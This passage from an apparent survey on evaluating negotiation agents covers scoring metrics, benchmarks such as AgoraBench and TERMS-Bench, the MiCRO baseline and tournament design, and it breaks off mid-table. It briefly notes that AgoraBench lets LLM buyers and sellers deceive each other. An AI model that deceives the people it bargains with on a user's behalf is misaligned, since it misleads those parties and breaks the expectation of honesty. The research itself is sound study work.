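The smallest scenario in the 2011 final, Nice or Die, has only three possible deals, and none is worth zero to both sides. Baarslag and colleagues call the middle deal fair but less efficient, because the parties' utilities add up to less than in the other two.

| | Deal A | Deal B | Deal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities | 0.16 / 1.00 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 1.00 / 0.16 |
| Distance to the Pareto frontier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
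| Joint utility | 1.16 | 0.60 | 1.16 |
| Nash product | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Worse-off party's utility | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

All three deals are Pareto-optimal, so distance to the frontier doesn't distinguish between them. The unequal deals, A and C, score higher on joint utility and the Nash product, while the equal deal, B, scores higher on the worse-off party's utility. Further measurement can't settle which ranking is right. An evaluator who thinks cooperation means creating as much value as possible should prefer A or C, and one who thinks it means not leaving the other side with very little should prefer B. Any cooperation score involves a choice like this, even if its designers made it unknowingly.

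The unequal deals could make sense for two parties that meet repeatedly. If they took turns getting 1.00, each would average 0.58, almost twice what the equal deal gives them. The agents in 2011 could not do this because they kept no memory between negotiations. LLM agents that deal with each other regularly might be able to, in which case an evaluator should score the whole series of deals instead of each deal separately.

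The Nash product's ranking of the unequal deals above the equal one is also fragile. If each party received r instead of zero when they failed to agree, the unequal deals would each have a Nash product of (1 − r)(0.16 − r), and the equal deal would have one of (0.3 − r)². The equal deal scores higher when r exceeds 0.125, so a small change to the outside option reverses the ranking even though the three deals are the same.

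Nash distance is ambiguous in this scenario because two deals, A and its mirror image C, tie for the highest Nash product. If the software measures from the first one it finds, say A, then C is 1.19 away, farther than the equal deal at 0.71, even though C ties with A. Measuring from the nearest of the tied deals fixes this.

The finalists' scores in Nice or Die show that individual utility rewards taking the deal worth 1.00 over settling for the equal deal. HardHeaded and BRAMAgent did best, averaging 0.571 each. No other deal is worth more than 0.30, so they must have taken 1.00 in at least 38% of their negotiations. IAMhaggler2011 came seventh of eight with an average of 0.300, which is what an agent would get by always settling for the equal deal.

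### Why ANAC used more than one score

In its early years, ANAC gave separate prizes for individual utility and joint utility, as Baarslag and colleagues report in their history of the competition. They don't explicitly say why, but there is a clear case for both. An agent represents one party, so individual utility measures whether it does its job. But if that were the only prize, teams would have no incentive to build agents whose deals are also good for the other side. An agent can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. HardHeaded won in 2011 on individual utility but would have placed only sixth of eight on joint utility. To combine the two into a single prize, the organisers would have had to decide how to weight them.

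In 2025 the main league used individual utility and Nash distance. Aydoğan and colleagues give neither a formula nor a reason for the second measure. A plausible reason is that Nash distance adds information about balance, which joint utility leaves out. However, a large distance can result from either waste or imbalance, and the distance alone isn't enough to tell which. In the job negotiation, the midpoint has a Nash distance of 0.22 because it is wasteful, and the lopsided deal has one of 0.34 because one side gets most of the gain.

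The supply chain league ranked agents by profit. In one of its two tracks, three agents tied for first place. One of them, AlmostEqualAgent (score 1.0892), tries to share the surplus roughly equally to reach agreements quickly, while another, CostAverseAgent (score 1.0896), concentrates on avoiding losses. Profit is evidently a poor measure of how an agent treats its partners, and treating them well was not a disadvantage in this case.

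### Deal rate and AgoraBench

Deal rate is popular in LLM evaluations because it is easy to compute and doesn't require knowing anyone's preferences. But a high deal rate can mislead, because an agent may accept deals that are worse for it than no deal, as GPT-4.1 sometimes did when selling to o3, or deals that are acceptable but poor.

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* introduces AgoraBench, a benchmark with good examples of the second problem. An LLM buyer haggles with an LLM seller over products such as cameras, shoes and wine. The nine market settings include ones where the seller has a monopoly, offers instalments or has a bad reputation, and in all but the simplest the parties may deceive each other. The seller's opening price is always above the buyer's budget, so the buyer must bargain to buy anything.

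The table compares two ways of running the buyer against a DeepSeek-v3.2 seller in negotiations over a single product. With ordinary prompting, the model reasons before each move and chooses its own offers. With a price schedule, a program raises the buyer's offers steadily from 50% to 100% of the budget, and the model writes the dialogue. Profit is the budget minus the price, or zero if there is no deal, averaged over all attempts.

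| Buyer | Method | Deal rate | Average profit | MERIT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Ordinary prompting | 99.6% | $22.5 | 1.849 |
| GPT-5.1 | Price schedule | 50.4% | $25.1 | 1.423 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | Ordinary prompting | 100% | $14.4 | 1.675 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | Price schedule | 12.2% | $6.3 | 0.333 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ordinary prompting | 99.8% | $6.1 | 1.457 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Price schedule | 67.1% | $40.6 | 1.856 |

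Neither a high nor a low deal rate is a sign of good bargaining. With ordinary prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed practically every deal but earned almost nothing. With the price schedule, it lost a third of its deals but earned more than six times as much. DeepSeek-v3.2 lost most of its deals when it used the schedule, and its profit fell by more than half.

MERIT, the benchmark's main score, is a weighted sum of three parts:

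MERIT = 1.0139 × consumer surplus + 0.8812 × negotiation power + 1.1049 × acquisition ratio

- Consumer surplus = (budget − price) ÷ (budget − seller's cost), which is the buyer's share of the surplus.
- Negotiation power = (opening price − price) ÷ (opening price − seller's cost), which is how far the buyer got the seller to come down.
- Acquisition ratio = the similarity between the product bought and the product wanted, which a language model computes from their names.

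The maximum MERIT score is 3, and a failed negotiation scores 0. The weights come from a survey in which 180 online workers read pairs of negotiations and chose the one that was better for the buyer. MERIT predicted their choices better than profit, with an AUC of 0.80 compared with 0.68 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This is a sensible way to choose weights, and it makes the choice of values explicit. But the workers judged only from the buyer's side, so MERIT doesn't measure whether the seller got a reasonable deal.

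Closing a deal also adds a lot to the MERIT score, whatever the price. When there is only one product, the acquisition ratio is 1 for every deal, which adds 1.10 points. For example, suppose a camera costs the seller $400 and has an opening price of $550, and the buyer's budget is $500. A buyer who pays the full $500 gains nothing but scores 1.40, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5's average with ordinary prompting. Paying $450 would score 2.20. This explains why MERIT ranks GPT-5.1's two methods in the opposite order from profit.

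The other parts have weaknesses too. Negotiation power goes up if the seller opens higher, even if the final price is the same. If the seller opened at $600 instead of $550, the buyer who pays $450 would score 0.75 instead of 0.67. When several products are for sale, the acquisition ratio never gets close to zero. A buyer who wanted premium wine but bought sparkling wine, the least similar substitute in the benchmark, still scores 0.56.

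Despite these flaws, MERIT was useful as a target. Putting the formula in the buyer's prompt raised the average profit of all three models, from $22.5 to $30.7 for GPT-5.1, from $14.4 to $24.1 for DeepSeek-v3.2 and from $6.1 to $19.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their deal rates barely changed. If only MERIT had gone up, it would have been hard to tell whether the models were bargaining better or just optimizing for the score.

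### TERMS-Bench: separate scores for separate failures

When two LLMs bargain, a poor result may be due to a weak buyer or a stubborn seller. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this ambiguity by using a program as the opponent. Their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, has an LLM negotiate a single price with the program for up to ten rounds. The evaluator knows the program's preferences and decision rules, but the LLM does not.

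At the start of each negotiation, the program draws a hidden type consisting of a reservation price, a level of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). It never accepts an offer worse than its reservation price. It accepts other offers with a probability that depends on the quality of the offer, its urgency, the time left before the deadline and how the LLM has been conceding. When it makes a counteroffer, it moves a fraction of the way from its last price to its reservation price. For example, with a fraction of 0.2, a selling program that last asked for 90 and has a reservation price of 60 would come down to about 84. Urgency increases the fraction and large concessions by the LLM reduce it, so an LLM that concedes quickly gets smaller concessions in return.

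GPT-5.2 puts the program's moves into words but can't change them. Messages from the LLM being tested don't affect the program's prices or decisions either, so TERMS-Bench can't measure persuasion or lying.

Each model played 1,800 negotiations, 1,200 with a price that both sides could accept and 600 without one. Zhang and colleagues report these figures for 13 LLMs, here with the best of their three simple baselines, which moves 30% of the remaining way to its limit with each offer:

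| Agent | Share of surplus | Deal rate | Share when a deal was made | Belief error | Rule violations | % of oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.694 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.222 | 0.00% | 76.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.686 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.218 | 1.33% | 76.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.660 | 98.2% | 0.672 | 0.229 | 0.00% | 72.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.640 | 99.8% | 0.641 | 0.260 | 0.06% | 69.9 |
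| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.639 | 99.7% | 0.641 | 0.271 | 0.00% | 69.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.618 | 97.5% | 0.633 | 0.228 | 0.61% | 69.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.606 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.228 | 0.00% | 66.6 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.604 | 98.2% | 0.614 | 0.237 | 2.06% | 67.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.601 | 99.1% | 0.606 | 0.212 | 1.50% | 65.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.597 | 97.1% | 0.614 | 0.236 | 0.00% | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.531 | 99.4% | 0.535 | 0.242 | 0.00% | 59.4 |
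| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.522 | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.247 | 0.06% | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.189 | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.251 | 0.00% | 22.2 |
| 30% baseline | 0.387 | 99.9% | 0.387 | – | 0.00% | 42.7 |

The first three columns cover only the negotiations where a worthwhile deal existed, and the first is the product of the next two. This split is useful because an agent can lose value by missing deals or by making poor ones. Every LLM except GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, closed at least 95% of these deals. Among the other twelve LLMs, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest deal rate and the lowest share of the surplus, while GLM-5.1 had the lowest deal rate and the highest share.

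Only Qwen3.6-Plus ever agreed to a deal when no good one was available, in one of its 600 negotiations. But the rule violations, which include offering a price beyond the agent's own limit, show that some models were less careful than this suggests. GLM-5.1 made such offers in negotiations without a worthwhile deal, but they didn't lead to agreements because the price was still unacceptable to the program.

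**Understanding the opponent.** Each LLM also reported an estimate of the program's hidden type, and the belief error is its average error across the type's three parts (0 is perfect). Grok 4.20 had the best estimates but was only ninth on surplus. The frontier models' estimates did not improve over the ten rounds. All 13 LLMs did worse, by 0.009 to 0.063 of the surplus, when the program's messages gave honest clues about its stance than when the messages were neutral. Zhang and colleagues think friendly messages led the models to concede too much, and pressure also made them negotiate worse.

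The oracle in the last column is a strategy that Zhang and colleagues computed by working backwards from the final round. It knows the program's rules but has to infer the program's type. To find out why LLMs do worse than the oracle, they reran negotiations and gave the LLM either the best possible estimate of the type or the true type. Even with the true type, 98% of the gap between GPT-4o-mini and the oracle remained, so its main problem was acting on information. For Claude Opus 4.7, the best estimate closed only 1% of the gap but the true type more than closed it, so its weakness was making decisions while still unsure about the opponent.

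The ranking stayed fairly similar when the researchers replaced the invented prices with ones based on Amazon price histories, with a rank correlation of 0.90 for the 11 models they retested. Difficulty affected the ranking more. In the hardest of five groups of negotiations, where there was typically less room for agreement, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from fifth to first and GLM-5.1 fell from second to ninth.

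GPT-4o-mini never agreed to a bad deal in the main test, but it did in a version with business accounts, where the agent's profit depends on the resale value, delivery costs, overheads and number of units. It walked away from 66% of these negotiations, and 32.6% of the deals it made lost money. A likely explanation is that the main test gives the agent its limit as a single number, while in this version it has to work out what it can afford. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 29% of the available profit, compared with 50% for the best simple baseline and 80% for GPT-4o-mini.

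TERMS-Bench is much better than deal rate at diagnosing a negotiator's weaknesses, but it measures how well the negotiator does for itself. Claude Opus 4.6 left its opponents about 30% of the surplus on the deals it made, and would have scored higher by leaving them less. Someone evaluating cooperation can use the same method but needs to add at least one measure of how well the other side does.

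### A minimum set of metrics

The most useful figures are both parties' average gains over their reservation values, reported separately for each role, with failed negotiations counted as zero. Reporting both gains distinguishes an agent that gains 0.40 while its partners gain 0.35 from one that gains 0.40 while its partners gain 0.05. Counting failures as zero prevents an agent from scoring well by closing only the easiest deals.

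Deal rate is worth keeping if the evaluator splits it into how often the agent agrees when a worthwhile deal exists and how often it agrees when none does. An agent that accepts everything will do well on the first rate and badly on the second. It also makes sense to report how often the agent offers or accepts terms worse than its own limit, because deal rate doesn't count a bad offer that the partner turns down.

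For scenarios with several issues, the distance to the Pareto frontier measures waste regardless of how the parties split the value. The evaluator should include failed negotiations here too, measuring the distance from the point where both sides get their reservation values. Otherwise an agent that insists on its favourite deal and usually fails will get a perfect score from its few successes. This metric adds nothing when the parties negotiate only over a single price.

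The smaller of the two parties' gains is the best default measure of how evenly they share the benefits. It is easier to interpret than the Nash product or the Nash distance, and its value judgement, that whoever gained less takes priority, is obvious. Evaluators who care more about total value can report joint utility alongside it. None of these figures measures whether the agent lied or whether its partner was satisfied, so those need separate tests.

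Combining all the measures into one cooperation score is usually a mistake, because two agents with the same score may have opposite faults. If a leaderboard needs a single number, its designers should state the weights and check whether other reasonable weights would change the ranking. They should also publish both parties' utilities for every negotiation, so that anyone who disagrees with the weights can recalculate the ranking.

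## Baselines an agent should be compared with

An agent's score is hard to interpret without knowing what a trivial strategy would have earned in the same negotiations. In AgoraBench, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a deal nearly every time, but this looked much less impressive next to the profit from a simple price schedule.

A baseline is a simple, fully known strategy or a theoretical benchmark that an agent is compared with. An evaluator can run a simple strategy in the agent's place, to see whether the agent does better, or as the agent's opponent, to see how the agent reacts to predictable behaviour.

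### Simple strategies

Random Walker, also known as Zero Intelligence, offers deals at random. Hardliner offers its own favourite deal every time and never concedes.

An agent playing tit for tat matches each concession with one of the same size, but it can measure the opponent's concessions only by its own utility. In the job negotiation, suppose the employer starts at €50,000 and five office days. Raising the salary to €55,000 lowers the employer's utility by 0.30 and raises the candidate's by 0.15. Dropping to three office days lowers the employer's utility by 0.20 and raises the candidate's by 0.35. A candidate playing tit for tat would therefore concede more than twice as much in return for the cut in office days, even though it was the smaller sacrifice for the employer.

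Time-dependent strategies ignore the opponent's offers and follow the clock. At each turn, they offer the deal whose utility is closest to a target:

target(t) = Pmin + (Pmax − Pmin) × (1 − t^(1/e))

Pmax and Pmin are the highest and lowest utilities the strategy will ask for, and t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline. The parameter e determines when the concessions come. If Pmax is 1 and Pmin is 0, the three standard versions have these targets:

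| Strategy | e | After a quarter of the time | Halfway | After 90% | At the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulware | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Conceder Linear | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Conceder | 2 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0 |

Kasbah's "anxious" sellers and AgoraBench's price schedule both followed the linear concession strategy, using prices instead of utilities. The 30% baseline in *TERMS-Bench* makes its biggest concessions first, like Conceder.

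### What a fixed opponent reveals

After the 2011 competition, Baarslag and colleagues ran the finalists against two probes, the very competitive Hardliner and the cooperative Conceder Linear, to see how readily each one conceded to each type of opponent.

They chose these two because a probe should be simple, regular and deterministic. A simple probe makes the results easier to attribute to the agent being tested. A regular probe keeps making offers until the agent has had time to show its behaviour, which rules out an opponent that accepts immediately. A deterministic probe reduces random variation between runs. Random Walker is neither regular nor deterministic, so it is suitable as a rival but not as a probe.

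The concession rate (CR) measures how far an agent moved from its favourite deal towards the opponent's:

CR = (1 − m) ÷ (1 − FYU), or 1 if m is below FYU

Here m is the lowest utility the agent demanded in any of its offers. FYU, the full yield utility, is what the agent would get from the opponent's favourite deal. Suppose an agent in Nice or Die offers the deal worth 1.00 to it twice, then the equal deal worth 0.30, then the first deal again. Its m is 0.30 and its FYU is 0.16, so its concession rate is (1 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.16), or 0.83. The final deal would be a worse measure of concession, because a failed negotiation gives both sides zero however much each conceded.

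The table shows the average rates over all eight scenarios from the final, with 30 repetitions.

| Agent | Place in the final | CR against Conceder Linear | CR against Hardliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded | 1 | 0.041 | 0.622 |
| Gahboninho | 2 | 0.219 | 0.907 |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 3 | 0.419 | 0.987 |
| AgentK2 | 4 | 0.232 | 0.435 |
| TheNegotiator | 5 | 0.071 | 1.000 |
| BRAMAgent | 6 | 0.141 | 0.642 |
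| Nice Tit-for-Tat Agent | 7 | 0.169 | 0.876 |
| ValueModelAgent | 8 | 0.239 | 0.667 |
| Boulware | – | 0.162 | 1.000 |
| Conceder Linear | – | 0.414 | 1.000 |
| Conceder | – | 0.571 | 1.000 |
| Random Walker | – | 0.848 | 0.904 |

HardHeaded, the winner, conceded less to Conceder Linear than any other finalist. Across the finalists and the simple strategies, agents that conceded less to this probe tended to earn more utility from it, and the concession rate accounted for 86% of the variation in utility (R² = 0.86).

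Against Hardliner the relationship was reversed and much weaker (R² = 0.20). Agents that conceded more tended to earn more, but Hardliner agrees only to its own favourite deal, so conceding most of the way earns nothing. An agent reaches a deal only if it gives in completely before the deadline, either by offering Hardliner's favourite deal or by accepting it.

These probes reveal habits, but they don't predict who wins a tournament. IAMhaggler2011 conceded the most to Conceder Linear and still came third, while TheNegotiator conceded the second least and came fifth. Ranking the finalists by how little they conceded gives an order that barely resembles the final placings, with a rank correlation of 0.21. (The scores of the agents in fourth to seventh place were statistically indistinguishable, so their order means little.)

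A low concession rate against Conceder Linear is a warning sign for an evaluator interested in cooperation, because this probe gives up everything if the other side waits. HardHeaded took its concessions and gave almost nothing back. IAMhaggler2011 conceded about as much to Conceder Linear as Conceder Linear does to a copy of itself.

The concession rate needs two changes before it suits LLM agents. It is calculated only from the agent's own offers, so an agent that accepts a terrible deal without ever proposing one looks firm. Including accepted deals in m fixes this. Because m is a minimum, a single mistyped offer can also make a tough negotiator look weak, so it's better to report the median over repeated runs than the mean.

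*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) measured the concessions of people and of small, now old OpenAI models in a negotiation where the seller's lowest price was $225,000. People settled at about $230,000, the middle of the range that both sides could accept. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled near $225,000, which gives the buyer nearly all the gain from the deal. This may be due to poor selling rather than skilled buying, because GPT-4.1-mini and two other models often revealed their lowest price early when selling, against their instructions. Testing the buyer and the seller separately against fixed probes would show how much each contributed.

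### MiCRO: small concessions without an opponent model

Part of the reason for starting ANAC was that researchers often tested new agents only against simple opponents such as the time-dependent strategies. Beating those is not much of an achievement. De Jonge (2022), in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains*, introduced a baseline that is almost as simple but much harder to beat. MiCRO, short for Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers, works as follows:

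1. Before the negotiation, rank all possible deals from best to worst for yourself.
2. At each turn, count the different deals you have offered so far (m) and the different deals the opponent has offered (n).
3. If m is no larger than n, the next deal on your list becomes the worst one you are willing to offer. Otherwise, it is the last new deal you offered.
4. Accept the opponent's latest offer if it is at least as good for you as that deal.
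5. If you don't accept, offer the next deal on your list when m is no larger than n. Otherwise repeat one of your earlier offers at random.
6. Never offer or accept a deal below your reservation value. If the next deal on the list is below it, repeat an earlier offer.

Suppose agents A and B both use MiCRO to choose among four deals:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's utility | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
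| B's utility | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

A opens with its favourite, a. This is worth only 0.1 to B, so B rejects it and offers its own favourite, d. Each side has now offered one deal, so A is ready to move to the second deal on its list, b. A offers b because it is worth 0.8 to A, while d is worth only 0.2. B has now received two different deals and offered one, so it is ready to move to the second deal on its own list. That deal is also b, so B accepts.

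The outcome has the highest joint utility and Nash product of the four, although neither agent tried to work out what the other wanted. The same happens in the job negotiation, where two MiCRO agents settle on €50,000 and one office day, after eight offers if the candidate goes first.

MiCRO resembles tit for tat but ignores the size of the opponent's concessions, which it can't observe. It treats any new offer from the opponent as one concession and responds with the smallest concession available. It needs only a complete ranking of the possible offers, not numerical utilities.

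De Jonge ran MiCRO in small tournaments with the top agents from four years of ANAC. Each row lists the rival with the highest average.

| Opponents | Scenarios | MiCRO / best rival, with self-play | MiCRO / best rival, without self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top four of 2012 | 9 | 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.66 / 0.66 |
| Top three of 2013 | 18 | 0.68 / 0.65 | 0.66 / 0.64 |
| Top three of 2018 | 18 | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.64 / 0.64 |
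| Top three of 2019 | 12 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.75 |

De Jonge slightly overstates MiCRO's advantage in describing it as clearly outperforming these agents. Without self-play, its lead is never more than about 0.02. The comparison also put the 2018 and 2019 agents at a disadvantage, because the 2018 agents were built for three-party negotiations and the 2019 agents for partial rankings. Still, MiCRO at least matched the best ANAC entrants with a sorted list and two counters, while entrants have used Gaussian processes, Bayesian learning and reinforcement learning to predict their opponents.

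MiCRO did less well when it entered the competition itself in 2022, finishing ninth of 19. De Jonge (2022) had anticipated this in *MiCRO Agent 2022*, the description submitted with the agent. MiCRO is hard to exploit, but it can't exploit weak opponents, so other agents can overtake it by scoring more points against them. It came second of 15 in 2023.

### Balanced scenarios

MiCRO's success depends partly on the scenario. If both parties go down their lists one deal at a time, there is eventually a deal that both have reached. The utilities the two sides have reached by then are their balance values. In the four-deal example, the first such deal is b, so the balance values are 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B.

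According to De Jonge's analysis, MiCRO never agrees to less than its balance value if the opponent is consistent. Roughly speaking, a consistent opponent doesn't reject a deal and then settle for a worse one without first trying to get the earlier deal back.

When the balance values are the two sides' utilities from a single Pareto-optimal deal, any deal that gives the opponent more than its balance value gives MiCRO less than its own, so MiCRO would not accept it. A consistent opponent therefore can't do better than its balance value, and it can get that much by using MiCRO too. This makes MiCRO a best response to itself among consistent strategies, provided there is enough time to go down the lists and delay doesn't reduce either side's utility. In 2024, De Jonge published a formal proof that MiCRO is optimal among consistent strategies under conditions that ANAC scenarios typically meet.

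A scenario is balanced if a good compromise has about the same rank on both lists. In 35 scenarios from 2012 and 2013, De Jonge compared each side's balance value with its utility from the deal with the highest Nash product. The two numbers were within 0.1 of each other for both sides in 29 scenarios, and within 0.05 in 20. De Jonge saw no obvious reason for them to be so close.

An unbalanced scenario is easy to construct. Suppose a camera costs the seller $400, the buyer's budget is $500, and the price can be any whole number of dollars from $400 to $500. Two MiCRO agents will meet at $450. If prices can instead go up to $600, the seller starts with 100 offers that the buyer can't afford, and the buyer concedes a dollar in reply to each. They end up at $500, which leaves the buyer with no gain.

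The camera example also shows why MiCRO needs adjusting for LLM benchmarks. Even in the balanced version, each side makes about 50 offers before they agree, while AgenticPay allows only 20 rounds and the bilateral-trade environment 10. Using price steps of $10 would cut this to about six offers from each side. Without this change, MiCRO will rarely reach a deal, and any LLM will look good by comparison.

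### More than two parties

In a negotiation with three parties, a MiCRO agent needs a rule for whose offers to count. In *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025) have the agent make a new offer only if every other party has made at least as many as it has. If it instead matched the number made by the most active party, two MiCRO agents would keep conceding in response to each other while a stubborn third party conceded nothing. Matching the average would leave a similar weakness.

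The rule as first written could cause a deadlock. One party might keep accepting an old offer that another kept rejecting, and nobody would concede because nobody was making new offers. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues solved this by treating the acceptance of a new deal as an offer.

They tested this version in ten scenarios from 2015 with the winners of the 2015, 2017 and 2018 competitions. MiCRO averaged 0.814, AgreeableAgent2018 0.805, PonPoko 0.796 and Atlas3 0.758. The gap between the first two is about two standard errors, and the researchers caution that it may not be statistically significant. MiCRO reached a deal in 92.6% of its negotiations, and AgreeableAgent2018 in 98.3%.

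Three MiCRO agents form a Nash equilibrium among these four strategies, meaning that no party would gain by switching to one of the other three. Three PonPokos do too, but they average only 0.746 each, compared with 0.837 for the MiCRO agents. For a party facing one MiCRO and one PonPoko, however, MiCRO was the worst of the four strategies, scoring 0.631, probably because three tough negotiators often fail to agree.

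### Strong strategy or easy scenarios?

De Jonge's main conclusion is that the classic ANAC scenarios are too easy, and that researchers should use harder ones or at least compare new agents with MiCRO. Alternatively, MiCRO may simply be a good strategy.

Both explanations are partly right. MiCRO's resistance to exploitation comes from the strategy, since a consistent opponent can't push it below its balance value in any scenario. But how good that value is depends on the scenario. In most ANAC scenarios it was close to an ideal compromise, so agents had little to gain by learning about their opponents. For the buyer of the camera that could cost up to $600, the balance value is no better than walking away.

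Running MiCRO and the learning agents on deliberately unbalanced scenarios would be a good way to test whether the old scenarios hid the value of opponent modelling. If they did, the learning agents should outperform MiCRO. The 2022 and 2025 experiments used only ANAC's own scenarios, so they don't test this. De Jonge still considers opponent modelling essential to negotiation in general.

LLM agents have a different problem with opponent modelling. They don't make good use of what they know about the other side. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told LLM agents what the other side valued in negotiations over several issues. The agents represented these preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but this did not reliably get them better deals. They often gave the other side what it wanted without asking for something important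 to them in return, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreement. Making the agents state a trade before each offer did not make the deals more efficient.

MiCRO would be an informative baseline because it has no information about the opponent. If an LLM with full information can't beat it, the LLM's understanding of the opponent isn't helping.

### Theoretical benchmarks

Game theory can supply a different kind of baseline, the outcome that fully rational parties would reach. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein analysed two parties who take turns proposing how to divide a surplus. Each round of delay multiplies a party's payoff by its discount factor, δ, so a higher δ means more patience. If both sides know everything, the first proposer offers just enough to make waiting pointless, and the other accepts at once. A buyer who goes first gets this share:

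(1 − δ of seller) ÷ (1 − δ of buyer × δ of seller)

With a δ of 0.4 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller, the buyer gets 0.1 ÷ 0.64, or 16%, if the buyer goes first. If the seller goes first, the buyer gets only 6%.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* uses a harder version in which one side has private information. A seller makes a product for 30 per unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. They negotiate the quantity and the total payment. The buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely.

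The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each side does as well as it can given its beliefs and updates those beliefs rationally after each offer. When the buyer goes first, the parties agree in the first round. When the seller goes first, a buyer with high demand accepts immediately, and one with low demand makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in the second round. The benchmark therefore averages less than half as many rounds as the LLMs took.

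The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, mainly in self-play. The prompts included all the numbers but not the equilibrium strategy. One reason the models took longer is that the sellers' opening offers averaged 60.5 units, about halfway between the two levels of demand. Unlike the equilibrium offer, a halfway offer isn't designed to make the two types of buyer respond differently.

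Patience had less influence on the models than it should have had in theory:

| δ of buyer / seller | Buyer's share in equilibrium | Buyer's share with LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 / 0.9 | about 13% | 40.2% |
| 0.9 / 0.4 | about 91% | 70.9% |

All nine models came closer to an even split than the equilibrium. This could reflect a preference for fairness or a failure to understand how much bargaining power patience gives, and the benchmark can't distinguish between the two. An evaluator could ask the models to calculate what each side would lose by waiting. If they get this right and still split evenly, fairness becomes the more plausible explanation.

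The study also counted agreements in which at least one side lost money. These made up 19.2% of negotiations for the weakest model in each family, 0.6% for the middle models and 0.0% for the flagships. Two old models that don't reason before answering, GPT-4o-mini (36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%), produced nearly all of them. A one-line program that rejects losses would score 0%, so detecting this failure doesn't require game theory.

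Each company's models also divided the surplus in a characteristic way. In self-play, buyers got an average of 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27.3% of the surplus when it sold to the other two companies' flagships, so the high buyer's share in self-play came at least partly from soft selling and doesn't show that Alibaba's models are the best buyers.

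The equilibrium is a limited standard for judging how well LLMs negotiate. An equilibrium strategy is the best choice against an opponent who also plays the equilibrium, but LLMs don't, so departing from it can be sensible. For example, when GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini each sold to the other, GPT-5.2 took 0.43 rounds longer and earned a profit of $931, compared with $680 for GPT-5-mini. The benchmark counts the extra time as waste, but it may well be why GPT-5.2 got the better price.

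The penalty for delay is also somewhat artificial. The discount factors are numbers in the prompt, and a round between LLMs takes seconds. The study describes the discounted results as a stress test. Qwen3-Max achieved 98.7% of the possible value before discounting, among the best of the nine models, but only 50.8% after it, the lowest. Its ranking therefore depends on the discount factors the experimenters chose.

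Finally, using an equilibrium as a baseline requires solving the game first, which is feasible for one product and two types of buyer but rarely for a realistic negotiation over several issues. If the opponent is a program, the evaluator can compute the best possible reply to it, as TERMS-Bench does with its oracle. The expected payoff of that reply is a better standard than an equilibrium because no agent could expect to earn more against that opponent.

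### Which baselines to include

An LLM evaluation should always include these comparisons:

| Baseline | What it means if the agent does no better |
|---|---|
| Accept the first offer that beats the reservation value | Bargaining gained it nothing |
| Conceder Linear and Boulware | Its concessions are no better timed than a fixed schedule |
| MiCRO | Any understanding of the opponent isn't paying off |
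| The same model with a plain prompt | The new prompt, tool or training didn't help |

The first baseline is more useful than Random Walker because LLM agents often agree too easily. The fourth applies only when the evaluator is testing a change to a model. The largest possible joint gain is also worth reporting as an upper limit. It is easy to compute when the evaluator knows both sides' preferences, and comparing the agents' joint gain with it shows how much value they wasted.

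The baselines should play the same scenarios as the LLM, in the same roles and against the same opponents. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) goes further and puts LLMs in the same tournament as rule-based, search-based, optimising and learned negotiators.

If the opponent is an LLM, the evaluator must also decide what the baseline will write. Messages can change the result even when the rules are otherwise the same. When the supply-chain study removed free text, the buyer's share in GPT-5-mini's self-play rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. An LLM that talks may therefore beat a silent program because of its messages, its offers or both. AgoraBench's price schedule avoids this problem because the same LLM writes the text either way, so the comparison mainly tests the LLM's bargaining strategy.

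## Choosing the opponents in a tournament

A deployed agent will meet opponents that are more varied and less predictable than the baselines, so evaluators usually run a tournament to cover that variety. The resulting ranking holds only for the pool of agents that took part. Another agent may win in a different pool, even if none of the agents has changed.

### The 2011 round robin

In a round robin, every agent negotiates with every other agent in every scenario, once in each role, and its score is its average utility. ANAC 2011 began with a qualifying round of 18 agents and 18 scenarios. The best eight agents then met in a final with eight scenarios. Eight agents form 28 pairs, so one run of the final took 28 × 2 × 8 = 448 negotiations. Baarslag and colleagues ran the final 30 times and published the payoff matrix below. Each number is the row agent's average utility against the column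 agent.

| | H | G | I | K | T | B | N | V |
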